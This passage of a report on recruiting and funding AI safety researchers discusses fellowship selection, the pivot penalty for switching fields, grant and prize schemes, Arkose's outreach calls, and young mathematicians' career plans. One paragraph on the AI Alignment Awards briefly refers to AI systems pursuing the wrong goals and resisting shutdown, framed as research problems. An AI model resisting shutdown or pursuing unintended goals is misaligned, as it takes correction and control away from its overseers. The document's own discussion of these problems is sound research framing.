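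AI agents may make the problem worse. The interviewees said experienced engineers notice when an agent writes badly designed code, whereas beginners often accept it. The interviewees also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

The forecast of about 2,000 new research fellows in 2026 may be low. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review by Weronika Żurek, gives a forecast of up to 2,500. Kidd estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, well above McAleese's count. Even if the field has 4,000 staff, 2,000 new fellows would amount to about one for every two people already employed.

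Żurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants but still leave some places empty. Organisers evidently believe that the next person on the list isn't good enough. They may be right, but with thousands of forms to read and little time for each, they must also be rejecting some applicants who are good enough. Hiring for jobs outside research follows a similar pattern. MATS hires about 2% of applicants for its operations posts. According to Żurek, vacancies for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

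Little is known about applicants who are rejected. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that each round of a fellowship produces hundreds or thousands of rejections, and urges organisers to direct people to other programmes and ways of improving. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. The returning applicants may have improved, or the weakest may not have reapplied. Kidd advises many rejected applicants to take a doctorate in computer science or a job at an ordinary technology company, though he admits that this can be deeply unsatisfying for someone who thinks powerful AI is close.

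Some alumni of selective programmes go on to advance AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. One of the 72 people who answered MATS's 2024 survey (1.4%) was doing this. MATS later learned of two more, and two of the three were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. People with such jobs may have been less inclined to answer. In MATS's longer-term career records, there are about eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities. If 75% are in safety, roughly 9% are in capabilities, several times the survey's figure.

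Defenders of MATS reply that safety is a much smaller field, so each person added to it matters more. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. A programme that sent 500 people to each would still lower the ratio of capabilities to safety workers from 10:1 to 7:1. Critics answer that the ratio is the wrong measure if safety research on current models also speeds up the development of stronger ones. They would count some of the 75% as harmful too. Habryka's worry about commitment could be tested by checking whether mentors had given lower marks for commitment to the alumni who went into capabilities.

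## Bringing in established researchers from other fields

Most people in programmes like MATS are still learning to do research. An established researcher already knows how and might be able to supervise others, which would ease the shortage of mentors. But someone who changes fields after fifteen years in number theory or computer vision loses collaborators, the benefit of knowing the literature, and a reputation among the people who review papers and grants. Economists have tried to measure that loss across science.

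### What a change of subject costs

Hill, Yin, Stein, Wang, Wang and Jones (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, studied millions of papers and patents. To measure how far an author had moved, they compared the journals cited in a new paper with the journals cited in the author's earlier papers. Each set of citations becomes a list of numbers, one for each journal, and the score is:

pivot = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists

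The score is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the author's earlier papers, and 1 if it cites none of those journals. A cell biologist who has studied one protein would score near 0 for a paper on a related protein and near 1 for a first paper on AI alignment.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the most cited 5% in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty for larger pivots appeared in nearly every field and grew over five decades. It applied to both productive and unproductive researchers, and at every career stage.

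One possible explanation for the penalty is that people change subject because their old work is going badly. The pandemic helps to test this, since researchers from many fields turned to COVID-19 in 2020 in response to a sudden need. Papers on COVID-19 attracted unusually many citations, but those by researchers who had moved furthest from their earlier work still had less impact than those by researchers from nearby subjects. Urgency and attention therefore did not remove the penalty, and there is little reason to expect AI safety to be different.

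An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the pattern, and wanted more on the benefits of moving. The penalty also describes only the first papers after a move, not the twenty years that may follow, because once a mathematician has written several papers on alignment, the formula no longer treats the next one as much of a pivot. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years will care most about those first papers.

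A rough calculation suggests that exceptional researchers can be worth recruiting even from distant fields, but that merely good ones should come from nearby fields. In Polish computer science, the top 1% of researchers write about twelve times as many papers as the average. If one of them lost 70% of that output by changing fields, they would still produce 3.6 times the average. Someone who had been twice as productive as the average would fall to 0.6 times. This is only an illustration, because the 70% penalty is measured in citations and the twelvefold figure in papers.

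Wentworth, who wants to recruit physicists, could reply that citations go to the kind of work a field already likes, so a physicist whom nobody cites may still be doing important work.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) also finds a penalty in doctoral admissions for people who apply in a new discipline. There is suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline removes about three quarters of this penalty. Students who switch disciplines are less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to have exceptional publication or citation records. This counts against the idea that recruiting outsiders is risky but occasionally brings in someone brilliant. However, these applicants had not yet had research careers, so the results are weaker evidence about professors.

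The finding about recommendations fits MATS's experience with its own selection, in which references from AI safety organisations were the most informative. An outsider could get such a reference by doing a small project with someone in the field, which is far cheaper than a fellowship.

### How much money it takes

Biomedical scientists in the United States usually choose their own topics and then apply to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for funding. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) explains that scientists are given this choice because they should know best which ideas are promising, but they also compete to be first and to win prestige, so they may not choose the topics society would prefer. The NIH therefore also sets some topics itself and invites applications.

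Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these targeted competitions to estimate how far money will draw scientists from their usual work. He concluded that even a small change of direction requires a substantial amount. The published abstract gives no figure, but Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces an earlier draft's abstract, which says that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting point of roughly $330,000 a year.

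Alignment is much further from a physicist's existing work than a related disease is from a biologist's. If the money needed to persuade scientists to switch rose in proportion to that distance, no funder could afford many physicists. But Myers was estimating how a broad population of scientists responds to money, and AI safety needs only a small number of them. Some would move for an ordinary salary, like the two physicists who volunteered in the comments under Wentworth's essay. An open call with moderate grants should attract these people first, so a funder doesn't need to pay enough to persuade their more reluctant colleagues.

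Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, perhaps by more than enough to cover the extra cost. In the 2018 draft he had judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research about equal, so the balance depends on details of the estimate. Either way, his result and the pivot penalty don't undermine the case for recruiting proven researchers, but they are reasons to favour people whose work is already close to AI safety, such as specialists in machine learning or learning theory, and to expect that others will need several years of support.

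### The Burroughs Wellcome awards

The Burroughs Wellcome Fund, an American charity that supports biomedical research, has paid scientists to move into biology since the 1990s. According to its *Early Career Outcomes*, the fund began by funding ten university training programmes between 1996 and 2000, which supported 367 trainees working between biology and the quantitative sciences.

The fund then began to support individuals. Its *Career Awards at the Scientific Interface* go to people who trained in physics, mathematics, computing or engineering and are now doing postdoctoral research in biology. Each award is worth $560,000 over five years, about thirteen times what MATS spends on one fellow's stipend and computing. The money covers the end of the postdoctoral period and the first three years on the faculty. The pivot penalty is probably greatest in these years, because a former physicist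 is then competing for posts and grants against people who have been biologists all along.

In *IASI Early Career Outcomes* (2020), the fund reviewed what became of people from its training programmes and concluded that such training can produce scientists who compete successfully for tenure-track posts. It described the results as "an early baseline rather than a comparative evaluation". The trainees had strong technical backgrounds before they started, and many might have won academic posts in their original subjects, so the results do not show how many careers the programmes changed. But they do address the practical worry that people who train between two subjects may be unable to get a job in either.

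Conditions in biology also helped the trainees. By the mid-1990s, biologists needed help to analyse the large amounts of genomic and protein data being produced, and physicists had been moving into molecular biology for half a century. Universities had biology departments that could hire the newcomers. A charity offering similar awards in AI safety would have to find departments willing to give alignment researchers permanent jobs, or pay for the jobs itself.

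### Grants, residencies and prizes in AI safety

The largest attempt to draw established researchers into alignment is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute runs with support from other governments, companies and charities. The institute reports that the first round, launched in 2025, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The maximum grant was £1 million. In its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, the institute invited people only beginning to explore the subject and said the work would need experts from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before".

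A grant has an advantage over a fellowship for someone in mid-career, because a professor can accept one without resigning, put two doctoral students on an alignment problem, and return to the old subject if the work leads nowhere. This makes it easier to try alignment research, but also easier to leave when the money runs out. Some applicants will also have described their existing research in the vocabulary of alignment, as academics often do when a new fund opens. The award totals don't separate newcomers from people already in the field, and the projects are too recent to show who will stay. In a few years the institute could apply the pivot measure to the recipients' papers to see how far each had moved and whether they had moved back.

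PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) began as a summer fellowship that paired researchers from subjects such as ecology, neuroscience and economics with mentors in AI safety. It has since added a programme closer to what Wentworth had in mind. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* announces six weeks of full-time work on applied mathematics and alignment, organised with Iliad, the group behind the ILIAD conferences. The organisers want residents to then raise charitable funding to start research groups or support other projects.

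That target is demanding, but it is useful because it counts people who continue instead of people who attended. However, six weeks is short compared with the five years that Burroughs Wellcome pays for. A resident who has left a university post will soon depend on funders who have little new work to judge, and may have to produce something visible quickly. Wentworth blames this pressure for leading researchers to work on easy problems. Whether residents continue therefore depends heavily on whether funders are ready to pay for the years after a residency.

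The ILIAD conferences take even less of a newcomer's time. The first, in Berkeley in 2024, brought together over a hundred people interested in the theory of alignment. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, recommends the conference and the Iliad Intensive, a month-long theory course for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. Established researchers can meet possible collaborators at a conference without committing to a change of career, so attendance is weak evidence that they will make one. The people most likely to come are also those who were already curious.

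Prizes let organisers pay for finished work instead of judging applicants. In late 2022 the AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for progress on how to stop an AI system from pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, or on how to build one that lets people shut it down. The winners included Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford who has continued to publish on the shutdown problem. His case shows that a well-stated problem can engage someone from outside computer science. But he worked at the Global Priorities Institute, which had close ties to effective altruism, so he already had some exposure to the subject.

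A prize also puts all the risk on the entrant. A tenured professor can spend three months on a losing entry without much harm, but a postdoc whose contract is about to expire usually can't. This is a reason to combine prizes with grants, which better suit people without job security.

### Writing to machine-learning researchers

The most detailed record of direct recruitment comes from Arkose, a small non-profit that approached experienced machine-learning researchers and engineers individually. It held calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. The average call lasted 37 minutes, and 96% of people had only one. Staff described the risks from advanced AI, explained how safety research connected to the person's own work, and suggested jobs, grants or courses. They could also introduce people to 41 advisers who worked in the field.

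Most of the calls (179) began with an email to someone who had published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences. Arkose emailed between 200 and 500 people a week, and 2.3% responded. At that rate, 179 calls would have taken at least 7,800 emails. In the earlier worked example, 5% of the people on the targeted list applied, including five suited applicants. At Arkose's response rate, the list would have yielded about two, and probably fewer, because applying is a much bigger commitment than agreeing to a call. A personal approach to a busy professional can therefore have as much trouble getting attention as an advertisement.

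After its first 223 calls, Arkose published a fuller breakdown of what people said:

| Result | People | Share of those called |
|---|---|---|
| Had a call | 223 | 100% |
| Gave feedback | 115 | 52% |
| Said it accelerated their involvement in AI safety | about 89 | 40% |
| Put the acceleration at one to three months | 42 | 19% |
| Reported a significant change of trajectory | 3 | 1% |

Arkose considered it a great outcome to get a senior researcher involved one to three months earlier. For the 42 people in the table, that adds up to between 3.5 and 10.5 years. For many of them, though, involvement may have meant reading papers or talking to colleagues rather than full-time research, which would make the total less impressive. People also gave this feedback straight after a friendly conversation, when they could only guess what they would do next.

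The three who reported a significant change may matter more than everyone else in the table. If the call led just one of them to spend ten years in safety research, that would nearly equal the highest estimate for all 42. Arkose sent people another form after six months, and those who replied described concrete steps of the kind people take before changing careers. Arkose did not publish individual careers for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't tell who stayed.

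Arkose closed for lack of money after applying to all the major funders of AI safety field-building. In its last appeal it asked for at least $200,000, which is less than MATS spends on stipends and computing for five fellows. Funders gave it little or no feedback. Its staff guessed that some funders might fear that a clumsy approach would put senior researchers off. That fear is reasonable, because there are few senior researchers to lose. But funders had better evidence about Arkose than they have about most videos, and they could have paid for an independent check on what the 311 people did next.

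### Recruiting people who build AI capabilities

Many researchers at those conferences work on making AI systems more powerful. Some people in AI safety particularly want to recruit them because they know how the most advanced models work and have less to learn than a physicist would. OpenAI appealed to such researchers when it announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, arguing that excellent machine-learning experts would be critical to alignment even if they had never worked on it. The company dissolved the team in May 2024. Researchers who move into safety within a company can lose their new posts when the company's priorities change.

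Recruiting capabilities researchers helps mainly by adding people to safety. Their departure from capabilities research, which supporters often mention as a second benefit, matters less because that group is much larger. In the invented example used earlier, 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. If 100 people move across, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 9:1. If safety instead gains 100 people from other fields, the ratio falls to about 9.1:1, which is also the result if 100 people move across and their companies replace them. A departure matters more if the person was one of a few whom the company couldn't easily replace.

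The researchers who are hardest to replace are also the most expensive to recruit. A charity can rarely match what an AI company pays them, though those who have already earned a great deal may not need a matching salary. Critics who think that safety research on current models speeds up AI development would not consider it a gain if these researchers moved into that work.

The LessWrong post *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, written by a mathematician in the summer of 2026, proposed reaching leading mathematicians before they took jobs at OpenAI. It said they were joining the company without having thought about the risk of human extinction for even five minutes. The writer believed it would be much easier to persuade many of them not to take such jobs than to turn them into alignment researchers. About twenty friends, colleagues and students put the chance of catastrophe above 5% after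 the writer explained the risks to them. These conversations sometimes required pressing people who would have preferred to change the subject, so the writer doubted they would work with mere acquaintances.

This is an unusually personal form of targeted recruitment. It may succeed where Arkose's emails got no reply, but each mathematician has a limited number of friends. Someone who believes the chance exceeds 5% could also decide to join an AI company, and people at those companies often give that belief as their reason for joining.

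### Mathematicians after the results of 2026

In 2026 AI systems solved a series of famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. If this leaves mathematicians looking for other work, AI safety might seem to have an unusual opportunity to recruit them. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions.

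*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% of the young mathematicians surveyed thought they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to continue in academic mathematics, while only 9% thought they had become more likely. *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8%, about twenty people, had decided to. Respondents volunteered, and mathematicians who are upset about AI may have been keener to answer. However, they replied before the Riemann proof, so the mood may have worsened since.

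These figures don measure moves towards AI safety. A mathematician who leaves academia can join a bank, a software company or a team that trains new AI models. Even if a quarter of the twenty who had decided to change course chose AI safety, the field would gain five people from this sample.

DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) also reports that more than half of those surveyed would rather leave mathematics than spend their time only digesting and explaining proofs found by AI. Their most common reasons for choosing the subject were to understand an area deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, followed by solving problems. If alignment research increasingly means checking what AI agents produce, many of these people may not want to do it. Work on the basic concepts of alignment, where nobody yet knows how to state the problem, might appeal to them more.

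Jacob Tsimerman's move is the best documented. Minutes after receiving the Fields Medal in July 2026, he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). He made the move because he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time and a machine-learning lab the best place to work on it (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*). The LessWrong post's writer knew of no other academic mathematician who wrote publicly about AI catastrophe. Tsimerman was therefore already concerned, so his case doesn't show that the year's results are bringing in colleagues who weren't.

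*Math for AI safety* presents open problems as entry points for such colleagues, and one of its writers has put many more into a public collection. AI models generated over 100 pages of these problems, arranged in eight research agendas. A companion project checks some submitted solutions by computer, so a newcomer with no contacts can prove that an answer is right. But AI systems are now good at solving problems precise enough to check this way, so a mathematician may contribute more by working out which problems are worth stating.

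Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether outsiders could do even that. One, who had spent years on the theory of alignment, thought the important parts were more philosophical than mathematical and said that pointing people at them didn't seem to work. Another thought many of the standard problems were too vague or too hard, and wanted someone to restate them in a way that kept them relevant to AI. A third asked whether presenting alignment questions as neat puzzles had ever persuaded a mathematician who was unmoved by the general arguments. People replied with new collections of problems and research agendas, but nobody gave an example of such a mathematician.

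A shortage of interested mathematicians may not be the main obstacle. One commenter, who was leaving a postdoc in mathematical physics for AI safety, reported that the learning theory team at Resolution, the new alignment organisation, had stopped taking applications because it had too many to handle. Its managers were spending their hiring time on less developed parts of the organisation.
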